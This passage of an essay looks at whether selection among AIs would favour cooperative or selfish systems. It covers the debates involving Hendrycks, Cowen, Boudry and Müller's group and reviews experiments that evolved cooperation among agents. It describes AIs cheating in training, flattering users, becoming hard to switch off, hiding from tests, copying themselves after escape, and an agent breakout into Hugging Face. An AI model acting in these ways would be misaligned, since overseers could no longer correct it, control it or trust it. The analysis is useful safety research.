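One effective remedy was to vary the safety training more, as Thompson proposed for his circuits and as random placement did for the coin. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So the same rewarded act can affect a model's later behaviour differently depending on how the training presents it, and a breeder who records only which agents cooperated would miss this difference.

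The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks where cheating could succeed. Their results show that training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it would in ordinary development.

### The dispute over humans

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution as their main example of selection producing unintended goals. They argue that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures that want other things. People enjoy sweet food and sex, for example, and have invented sweeteners with almost no calories and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who train an AI for one purpose should expect it to want something else, especially once it has options that did not exist during training.

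Their premise about humans is largely right. Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible, even when it would take little effort. A man could father many children by donating sperm, for example, but few men try to. Langosco and colleagues give the same explanation for humans as for their agents. Food and love are easier to pursue than genetic fitness, and they provide much more frequent feedback. A person knows immediately whether a meal was good, but may wait decades to learn how many grandchildren they will have.

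Still, human values are closely related to reproduction. Most people want children and care a great deal about the ones they have. The human case supports the claim that selection can produce goals that differ from the selection criterion. It gives less support to the stronger claim that the result will be bad for whoever set the criterion, because evolution is a single example and nobody set its criterion or watched for mistakes.

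Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, denies that we can learn much about AI training from human evolution. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he criticises the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He points out that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It selected genes that build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain sources of pleasure, and each person then acquires values through experience. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will act.

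Pope also thinks ice cream is a poor example of a goal failing in new conditions. Modern people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. Nobody learned to like something else in the ancestral environment and then pursued ice cream by mistake. On this view, ancient and modern humans are like two systems trained on different data, whereas the CoinRun agent is one system whose training ended before its conditions changed.

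This difference weakens any direct inference from humans to AI, but it does not show that direct training is reliable. Langosco and colleagues adjusted the CoinRun agent's network directly, with a reward for exactly what they wanted, and it still learned the wrong goal. The Anthropic study found a related problem in a much larger model. These experiments are better evidence about AI training than human evolution is, and they support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion without relying on the analogy.

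They also support part of Pope's optimism. The developers of CoinRun agents could see what had gone wrong and correct it by training them on a few unusual levels. Evolution could not adapt human ancestors to contraception before it existed. How much this advantage helps depends on whether developers notice a problem early enough and can still retrain the system.

Pope's distinction is awkward for breeding plans like Cannell's. A breeder who selects finished networks and copies them is at least selecting the systems that will act. Cannell's developers would instead select a design, and the released system would acquire its values from different data. This is much closer to human evolution than ordinary AI training is, so the human case is more relevant to Cannell's plan than to the systems Pope has in mind.

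### Whether evolution succeeded with humans

Cannell sees the human case as good news. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), he argues that we should judge evolution by its own standard, the number of copies of genes. There are more than 8 billion humans, while our closest ape relatives number in the hundreds of thousands. If human brains had developed goals that were badly misaligned with reproduction, he would expect the population to have collapsed.

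His figures are more impressive because most of the growth happened in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. Before farming there were only a few million people. Their descendants moved into villages, cities and industrial economies and kept having children, so human desires led to successful reproduction across several major changes in how people lived.

However, natural selection acts mainly on relative fitness, not on the size of the species. If everyone has twice as many children, the population grows but no variant makes up a larger share of it. Selection among individuals can even shrink a population, as it did with Wade's control beetles. The size of the human population is relevant because it shows that people were good at surviving and raising children, but it does not measure how closely their goals match the criterion by which genes compete.

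Recent birth rates also make the success look less secure. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have fewer than about 2.1 children each on average, the rate that would keep the population stable without migration. If the rate stayed at 1.5, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and after ten generations the population would be about 3.5 per cent of its original size. This calculation is not a forecast, because birth rates may change and selection might favour inherited traits that lead people to want more children.

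More food and better medicine allowed people who wanted sex and cared for their children to leave more descendants. Contraception let them satisfy many of the same desires while leaving fewer descendants. The result could change without any change in the desires, just as "move right" could stop leading to the coin without any change in the CoinRun agent.

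## Whether open competition among AIs would favour cooperative ones

Perhaps no single person or group will choose what advanced AIs are like, just as nobody chose what evolution would make humans want. Companies, governments and private users will each copy the systems that suit them, and AIs may also trade with one another. Some writers welcome this because they expect competition under good rules to reward cooperation, while others expect competition to reward AIs that put themselves first.

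### Making cheating unprofitable

In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed computational markets, in which programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another. They compared these markets with biological ecosystems, where an animal can prosper by eating others. A market that prevents force and theft allows only exchanges that both sides accept, so a program prospers by offering something others want. A computer can enforce such rules by preventing programs from changing one another's memory.

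The economist Robin Hanson also prefers many competing AIs to a single dominant one. He argued in 2009 that it matters more for humans and AIs to share a good law than to share values. AIs with different aims need property rights and contracts to deal with one another. If the same law protects people, an AI that robs them weakens rules that other AIs depend on, so those AIs have a reason to stop it.

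J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, expects machines to become more virtuous than people. In *Beyond AI* (2007) he treats morality as a long-term benefit to agents who have to deal with one another. A machine that plans far ahead has more to gain from a good reputation, and it could let others inspect its program to prove that it will keep its promises.

In 2023 the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed giving each AI a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and rewarding AIs that expose wrongdoing by others. People could then supervise AIs cleverer than themselves, because equally clever rivals would do the investigating.

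A simpler hope, common on forums such as LessWrong, is that users will select cooperative AIs. Someone whose assistant lies to them or deletes their files will probably switch to another. Users would then select for AIs that are friendly in everyday use, which is more varied than a breeder's tests.

Most of these proposals try to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose breaking a rule gains an AI 10 units and getting caught costs it 50. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

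10 > 50p,

so it pays only if p is below 20 per cent. Brin's informers would raise p, and Hanson's law would supply the penalty.

An honest AI may lose even when enforcement is good. Suppose an AI has 100 opportunities to cheat, with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught in 95 of them and a 10 per cent chance in the other five. A flexible AI, which cheats only when it expects to gain, cheats five times and gains 5 units on average each time. It finishes 25 units ahead, on average, of a strict AI that never cheats, although enforcement deterred 95 per cent of the cheating.

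Hall's idea of inspection could reverse this. If customers could verify that an AI was strict, and together paid it more than 25 units extra, the strict AI would do better. Nobody can yet verify strictness by reading the weights of a large neural network. Customers might also pay only for an AI that never cheats them, and ignore the harm if it cheated strangers on their behalf, just as a breeder who judged each hen by its own eggs ignored the harm it did to cage-mates.

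### Hendrycks's premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that open competition would favour selfish AIs. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

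He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. He considers an AI that takes over someone's job to be often selfish in this sense. The definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but less alarming, because an AI could be selfish in this way and still allow its owner to switch it off.

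Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for natural selection to argue that it applies to AIs. He expects variation because armies, firms and private users want different specialized AIs. Retention, his word for heredity, requires only some similarity between successive versions. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something from its predecessors if its developers reuse their design, data or training environment.

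Some traits that help an AI spread, such as accuracy, are good for its users, but others are not. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, and Hendrycks fears that people will reward AIs for telling them what they already believe. He also argues that an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to survive than one so involved in a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance, whether or not either AI wants to survive.

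All this could happen while people still decide which AIs to copy, but Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control. In his scenario, a company checks an AI's work carefully at first, then stops because it hasn't had to correct anything for months. It gives the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and authority over staff, and rivals have to do the same or fall behind. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law outperforms one told never to break it, because it has more options. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

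He argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites the change from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to systems that teach themselves. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was much stronger, but its decisions were harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance, but not that AIs have become more selfish, which is a separate trait.

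### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Hendrycks accepts that selection can produce cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. But he doubts whether AIs would extend such behaviour to people.

Reciprocity lasts only while people have enough to offer. Direct reciprocity requires w > c/b, where w is the chance of another meeting, c is what the AI gives up by helping and b is the value of human help to the AI. With w = 0.9 and c = 1, the AI does better by cooperating if b is 3. If b falls to 1.1, c/b rises to about 0.91 and the AI does better by stopping. Human help is still worth slightly more than what the AI gives up, but not enough to offset the risk that the relationship ends. Hendrycks compares people in this position to ravens, which humans rarely cooperate with because ravens have little to give in return.

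An economist could object that humans would still have some work to sell to AIs, because two sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The more capable side saves time by specialising. But these gains do not guarantee that people could earn a living, or that AIs would respect the property of people they could easily rob.

Kinship gives even less protection. Hendrycks points out that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He reverses the condition for kin selection, which should be r > c/b, but this does not affect his conclusion. An AI might help copies of itself by helping a similar AI, but not by helping a person.

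Group selection would favour AIs that cooperate with humans only if including humans made a group more successful. Hendrycks expects groups made up only of AIs to outcompete groups that include humans, unless humans add something the AIs lack. Competition between groups can also increase hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but viciously attack other troops. The mechanisms that make AIs cooperate could likewise unite them against humans, if AIs regard one another as members of their group and humans as outsiders.

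However, Hendrycks also warns that evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict. It seems unlikely that they could be both united and constantly in conflict, although rival alliances might each ignore human interests. Brin's proposal depends on AIs remaining rivals, because AIs that trusted one another completely would have little reason to report each other to humans.

More intelligent AIs might instead become more moral, as the philosopher Peter Singer thinks humans have done by widening the circle of beings they care about. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. The second condition might fail if, for instance, an AI tried to maximise total pleasure and decided that humans take up too much space and energy. If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true,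 the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent.

Hendrycks does not consider the outcome inevitable. He recommends better training objectives, internal checks that work like a conscience, and institutions in which cooperative agents band together against exploiters. The last is close to Brin's idea, so Hendrycks and Brin disagree more about what would happen without a remedy than about the remedy itself.

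### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the argument in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent and asked why such an extreme conclusion did not rest on a formal model, when such models are common in biology and economics.

He wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least for a while. Most people do not look for ruthless employees, so it is not obvious that they would look for ruthless AIs. He also wanted it to assume that people can use contracts to influence AIs, as they do when they hire someone whose work they cannot watch.

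An owner who pays a fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try hard, which is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. If the owner instead charges the worker a fixed fee and lets them keep whatever they earn, the worker gains the full value of any extra effort. This works perfectly if the worker does not mind risk, and Cowen suggests that it might work with AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk would need a safer contract and would put in too little effort, but they would still do a fair amount of work. If they stopped working altogether, people might stop investing in them.

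Such a contract works only if the AI cares about its pay and cannot simply take the money. It is also weak at deterring very large harms. If an AI owns assets worth 1 million dollars, the threat of a fine above that amount adds no deterrence, even if its mistake could cause 1 billion dollars in damage.

Cowen's assumption about users is stronger, but an AI can please people without serving them well. Hendrycks had already suggested that AIs might spread by flattering their users. A useful model would therefore need to distinguish what users want from what they can observe, and include the effects on people who are not users. Models covering parts of what Cowen asked for appeared in 2026, including one of an economy in which AIs police one another and one of AIs that depend on humans for repair.

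### Two meanings of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI development to domestication, think Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two different senses. As they explain in *The Selfish Machine*, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not specify who does the selecting, so they apply both to lions competing on a savannah and to dogs in a kennel where the breeder keeps the gentlest. Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AIs undergo natural selection, but his reason for expecting them to be selfish comes from wild animals, where no one chooses which ones breed.

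In the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how accurately parents pass on traits and how gradual the changes are. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case on many of these dimensions. Firms borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products, and engineers sometimes replace a design completely. Most importantly, people have some idea of what they want and discard systems that do not provide it.

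Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, even if it is dangerous. Aggressive dog breeds are domesticated in this sense, and a military AI that people breed to kill would be too. Their argument therefore implies that harmful traits in AIs would come from what people select for, not that AIs will be harmless.

Hendrycks could reply that nobody in a market intends the overall result. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer despite fierce competition. Passengers wanted safe flights, and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, though some early critics had predicted it would not.

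Aviation shows that competition can reward safety when customers are among the victims and accidents are impossible to hide. Some AI products meet these conditions, but others may mainly harm strangers, or cause damage that nobody traces back to them. The paper also acknowledges that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few well-understood ways of failing, and that developers understand AI less well. It argues that people can still direct selection without this understanding, as farmers did when they bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

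They also consider an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They think this explanation is nearly circular, because the AI would already need to be selfish to have something to hide. That is a good objection to the claim that selection *creates* selfishness. It is less reassuring to a breeder, since a selfish motive could first arise as a side effect of training and selection could then preserve it.

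### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up the dispute in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) with a paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They are mainly worried about ecosystem selection, because even very simple digital organisms have repeatedly evolved into cheats and parasites when competing without supervision.

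An AI would not need superhuman intelligence to become dangerous in this way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. AIs and humans also depend on some of the same resources, so AIs that copy themselves efficiently might eventually divert what people need to survive.

Trying to remove such systems could make them harder to control. Suppose each attempt deletes 99 per cent of ordinary escaped AIs but only half of a rare variety that hides well. If that variety starts as one copy in a million, and the survivors multiply between attempts, it makes up about 11 per cent of the population after three attempts and 86 per cent after four. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

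Boudry first replied in essays, including one in Quillette in May, and then in a short PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July. His fullest reply is *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that escaped AIs would be very difficult to eliminate, but he doubts that current research is producing such AIs.

One of Boudry's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of software agents and the system tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards ecosystem selection. Boudry points out that researchers chose the tests, which are programming problems, and that success on them largely decides which agents have descendants. He sees this as still a form of breeding, although the breeder no longer designs each variant.

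Müller and colleagues argued that control is already less centralised than the comparison with farming suggests. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published its weights. A company may select for obedience, and then platforms select for attention, markets for speed, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that these are just many breeders with different aims, and that dogs did not all become selfish even though thousands of people bred them without a common plan.

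This answer works for traits that only some breeders want. But if being hard to switch off helped an AI to succeed as a salesman, a companion and a criminal's assistant, many breeders with different aims could still select for it without meaning to. How many such traits exist is an empirical question that evidence from dogs can't settle.

Boudry also doubts that escaped AIs would end human civilisation. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But he and Friederich had earlier noted that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so the first comparison is weaker for an AI that altered itself as it spread. Boudry mentions an exception to the second comparison, the large animals that humans hunted to extinction. He still expects domesticated AIs to help people fight escaped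 ones, though that would depend on the domesticated AIs remaining cooperative.

### The authors' answer, and Boudry's

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even selection by human breeders can go wrong. As AIs become more complex, people will have to evaluate them by what they do instead of how they work. This makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out.

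A system that fails on 3 occasions in 10,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 independent tests in a row, yet it would fail about 300 times in a million uses. The estimate of 300 assumes that the system fails as often in use as in testing, which may not be true in new conditions.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging AIs only by their behaviour carries risks, but repeats that breeders have always worked this way. That is true, but an unexpectedly dangerous bull is a local problem, whereas a company can install the same faulty AI on millions of computers at once.

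They also disagree about whether current AIs deceive people. Müller and colleagues think deception would give AIs leverage over humans, which could help the AIs acquire the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry accepts only that language models produce text that looks deceptive. A moth's mimicry is deceptive in the biological sense because it helped the moth's ancestors reproduce, but he argues that once a language model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. He cites Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training methods, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

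For a breeder, however, whether the tests can be trusted matters more than the biological definition. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test and then replicated quickly elsewhere, without any intention of fooling him. A model's behaviour can also affect what people copy next if developers keep the versions that users prefer. Boudry's best answer is that developers will train against deception when they discover it, but this again depends on their ability to detect it.

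Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that regulators should not wait for certainty when society might collapse. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He thinks it led people to reject nuclear power and burn more fossil fuel, and to withhold Golden Rice, a crop that provides vitamin A. But he accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may call for a stricter rule, and he supports banning the release of AI agents that replicate themselves.

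### How long people will control copying

This exchange leaves a fairly narrow disagreement. Both sides think unsupervised evolution of AIs would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. Boudry thinks people firmly control which systems get copied and can keep doing so for some time, though he expects some AIs to escape eventually. Müller and colleagues think this control is already weakening and that the transition could come quickly.

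Humans can also keep control over which AIs are copied after they lose control over how AIs are designed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case where humans still allocate computing power, and so decide which lines of AI grow, while existing programs determine what their successors are like. This is still breeder selection, but the breeder can choose only among the candidates that AIs produce. Boudry could correctly call these systems domesticated long after humans had stopped designing them.

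For AIs that do escape, the dispute would be easier to measure using R, a number from the study of epidemics. Here, R is the average number of new copies an unauthorised AI makes before someone removes it. If an AI makes a copy every ten hours and people remove it after eight hours on average, R is 0.8. One escape then leads to an average of five AIs, including the original, and the copies eventually die out. If removal takes 20 hours, R is 2 and the number of copies grows. Escapes that die out can still matter, because each new copy is another chance for a change that raises R above 1.

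Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They say this ability is not yet a result of evolution. The experiments show that AIs can take one step towards ecosystem selection, but not that they can keep copying themselves outside a laboratory while people try to stop them.

Rana and Singh suggest that an auditor could recognise the remaining steps by asking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its instructions, memories or code persist in those instances, whether something produces variation, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system has access to resources such as the internet or robots. Developers would record the ancestry of prompts, memories and model changes. If the records were reliable, auditors and developers could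 see how much copying took place without human approval and whether that copying was making any trait more common.

Boudry says a Darwinian explanation of deception would require evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that the tendency to deceive is heritable and helps them succeed in the environment where selection actually takes place. He believes the opposite is happening so far, because developers retrain deceptive models and newer models do better on alignment tests. Müller and colleagues could accept those scores and still worry, because a model that had only become better at passing tests would also score higher.

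They do not say what finding would reassure them. Their demand for complete control implies that they would want proof that no AI can reproduce without permission, and a way of checking AIs that does not rely only on behaviour. But they do not want regulators to wait for the evidence Boudry asks for, because by the time many generations of deceptive AIs had outcompeted honest ones, it might be too late to regain control.

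In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* called this clear evidence against Boudry, because the agents had moved between services for a weekend without human intervention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. That makes the incident strong evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence of ecosystem selection, which would also require the agents to leave varied descendants, some better than others at spreading.

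## Experiments that evolved cooperation among artificial agents

Boudry wants to see what selection does to AIs over many generations, and researchers can run those generations quickly in a laboratory. Since 2018 several teams have tried to evolve cooperation among artificial agents, first with small neural networks and later with language models. Almost all of them studied how agents treat one another rather than how they treat people.

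### Apples and dirty water

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used two simple video games, each with five players drawn from a population of 50 agents. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while someone keeps a distant reservoir clean. Agents get one point per apple and none for cleaning, so each does better by leaving the cleaning to others. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too fast destroys the supply.

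The agents learned by trial and error to increase the total of their game points and an inner reward. A tiny neural network calculated the inner reward from the points each player had recently earned. It could, for example, give an agent a bonus whenever other players found apples. Evolution shaped this network by copying successful versions with small random changes, continuously during training instead of in separate generations. Fitness counted only points from the game, so an agent could not become fitter just by giving itself a large bonus.

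Agents without an inner reward ended up with a combined score of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own evolving inner reward did not help in Cleanup when the groups were random, and helped only moderately in Harvest. The researchers then sorted agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators played with cooperators. Scores became very high for agents that also had an inner reward, but sorting did not help agents without one.

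In the last arrangement, all five players in a game shared the same inner reward network, which evolution selected by the group's total score. The networks that chose each agent's moves were still selected by individual scores. This worked as well as sorting, even when groups were formed at random.

An example shows why sharing an inner reward matters. Suppose an agent gives up 10 apples to clean, and its cleaning produces 25 apples, divided equally among the five players. A lone cleaner loses 5 apples overall while each of the others gains 5, so an inner reward that makes only its owner clean will die out. If all five players have that inner reward, each gives up 10 apples and gains 25, and no rival inner reward in the group can benefit from their work. Muir's whole-cage selection of hens likewise removed the advantage of exploiting one's neighbours.

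The agents had no cooperative habits at the start, so the experiment is good evidence that selection can create cooperation when suitably arranged. But different inner rewards evolved in the two games. Rewarding an agent for others' success was enough in Cleanup, while Harvest seemed to require a more complex reward. The team did not test either game's inner reward in the other game.

### Donations between language models

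Language models bring habits from their training into an experiment. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An experiment that starts with a model like Opus would therefore show a lot of cooperation before any selection takes place.

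In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. A donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

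After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run continued for ten generations and used the same model for every agent. There were five runs for each of three models. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those using Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those using GPT-4o became less generous.

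Even with Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. The first generations in the successful runs gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a certain level of initial generosity. That is plausible, but the three most generous starts would be the three successes one time in ten by chance alone.

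The condition for cooperation through reputation, q > c/b, does not explain why the models differed. A gift doubles in value, so c/b is one half, and donors knew something about their partner's record in every round except the first. GPT-4o's agents had the information they needed but still did not develop cooperation based on it.

In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option seemed to help populations of Claude agents, which used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

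### Separating selection from rewriting

The new agents in this experiment did not copy the survivors' strategies exactly. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if the choice of survivors has no effect. Suppose new agents give 5 percentage points more than the survivors, who are no more generous than the agents that dropped out. Replacing half the population then raises average giving by 2.5 points per generation, so a population that starts by giving 50 per cent would give 72.5 per cent by the tenth generation.

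Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. New agents were often more generous than survivors in the best Claude run, and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. There is also some evidence of selection, since survivors were more generous than losers in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes did not include runs with randomly chosen survivors, which could help separate the two effects.

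In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in an experiment on arithmetic. They ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents for 25 rounds, ten times in each condition. The agents differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using a reworded version of a profitable agent's instructions.

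In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the control, where the researchers removed and copied agents at random, it rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise in the control may be due to chance, but if not, rewording alone could account for about half of the improvement in the market. A similar bias could explain much of the rise in generosity among Claude's agents.

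A second market charged agents for the length of their output but not for mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents that showed less working also got more answers wrong. The agents had no information about the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been exploiting the market deliberately.

### Newer models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

No one seems to have directly repeated the donation experiment with current models. A closely related paper, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), extends a 2025 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

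Each simulated population had 12 agents, and each agent drew its strategies from one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each copy replaced another agent. Each simulation ran until the whole population had the same attitude, with no fixed number of generations. If payoffs did not affect reproduction, each attitude's chance of taking over would roughly equal its starting share of the population, which provides a baseline.

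The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population, using the simplest of three prompts. "Errors" means each player's move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
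| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Baseline without selection | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Selection worked against aggression in every column, but only slightly when the population started with an aggressive majority and players made errors. At this error rate, at least one player's move goes wrong in 19 per cent of rounds, so two cooperators play about five rounds on average before the first error. That error can set off retaliation, as it does between tit-for-tat players.

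When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the aggressive ones improved the most. In runs without errors that began with an aggressive majority, aggression took over 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without this prompt. A developer who asks a model to improve its agents' strategies could therefore unintentionally make exploitation more successful.

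The results also conflict over which companies' models cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this study, although another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had done worst in the donation game. Affonso found that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The games and methods differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone breeding AI systems for cooperation can't assume that a new version of a model will behave like the last.

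### Larger groups

Cooperation was less successful in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models wrote strategies for 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Users then tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. This setup is closer to ecosystem selection than the other experiments, because no breeder decides which agents to keep.

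In one of the three games, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles all contributions and divides them equally. Contributing 1 unit returns 2/n to the contributor, where n is the size of the group. The contributor therefore loses

1 − 2/n.

This is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. If everyone contributes, however, each player earns 2 instead of 1, whatever the size of the group. Players see only how many others contributed, so they cannot single out a free rider. They can stop contributing, but that hurts everyone else too.

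In the larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and the population earned little. This is consistent with Zúñiga Bolívar's results, because a player in a two-person game can direct retaliation at the partner who defected. Commercial AI agents that share a website or a computing service may often be in larger groups.

### Evolving rules for a group

Another approach is to select the rules that a group follows. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, put six language-model agents in a small simulated world, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. Over 30 iterations, a language model revised three populations of ten rule sets, keeping mainly those that scored well.

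The score for a group was

0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is the share of the projects completed, V the share of agents alive at the end, and C the frequency of attacks and theft. Since four of the six agents always die, the highest possible score is 0.6. The best evolved rules averaged 0.556 over ten runs. Rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332.

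The evolved rules and the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest both eliminated conflict. The evolved rules did better only because productivity rose from 30 to 91 per cent. They required agents, for instance, to deposit materials immediately, and agents spent far less time talking. The experiment shows that selection can find efficient rules for teamwork. But depositing also protected an agent from elimination, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would help others to their own disadvantage.

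### Selecting for approval

Selection can also depend on how a judge rates the agents. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a society from 2000 to 2050, with a new generation of agents and new social norms each decade, such as protecting the environment and sharing the benefits of technology. Agents had personalities, jobs and worldviews. A language model scored them on their behaviour and their answers to a questionnaire, and the highest scorers survived and had offspring with a mixture of their traits.

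The team ran each experiment three times with six different language models. The evolving populations adapted to new norms better than two kinds of agent that learned from feedback without selection. Those agents scored lower when the norms changed, partly because they remembered the old ones. Some members of an evolving population were likely to suit the new norms already, just as Thompson found that one of the runner-up circuits worked in another part of the chip.

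An agent that was merely good at writing answers that the judge, GPT-4, scored highly would also survive. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were close to those of human judges, which makes the scoring more credible but does not rule out such agents. The method would also select agents that follow harmful norms if society adopted those norms, so the team recommends regular oversight.

### Cooperation outside the conditions of selection

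Several of these experiments varied the partners or the conditions, but mostly while selection continued:

| Experiment | Unfamiliar partners | Weaker partners | Changed conditions | After selection stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | New groups from the same population | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vallinder and Hughes | New partner each round, same model | Not tested | Separate runs with other payoffs | Not tested |
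| Li and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | New norms each decade | Not tested |
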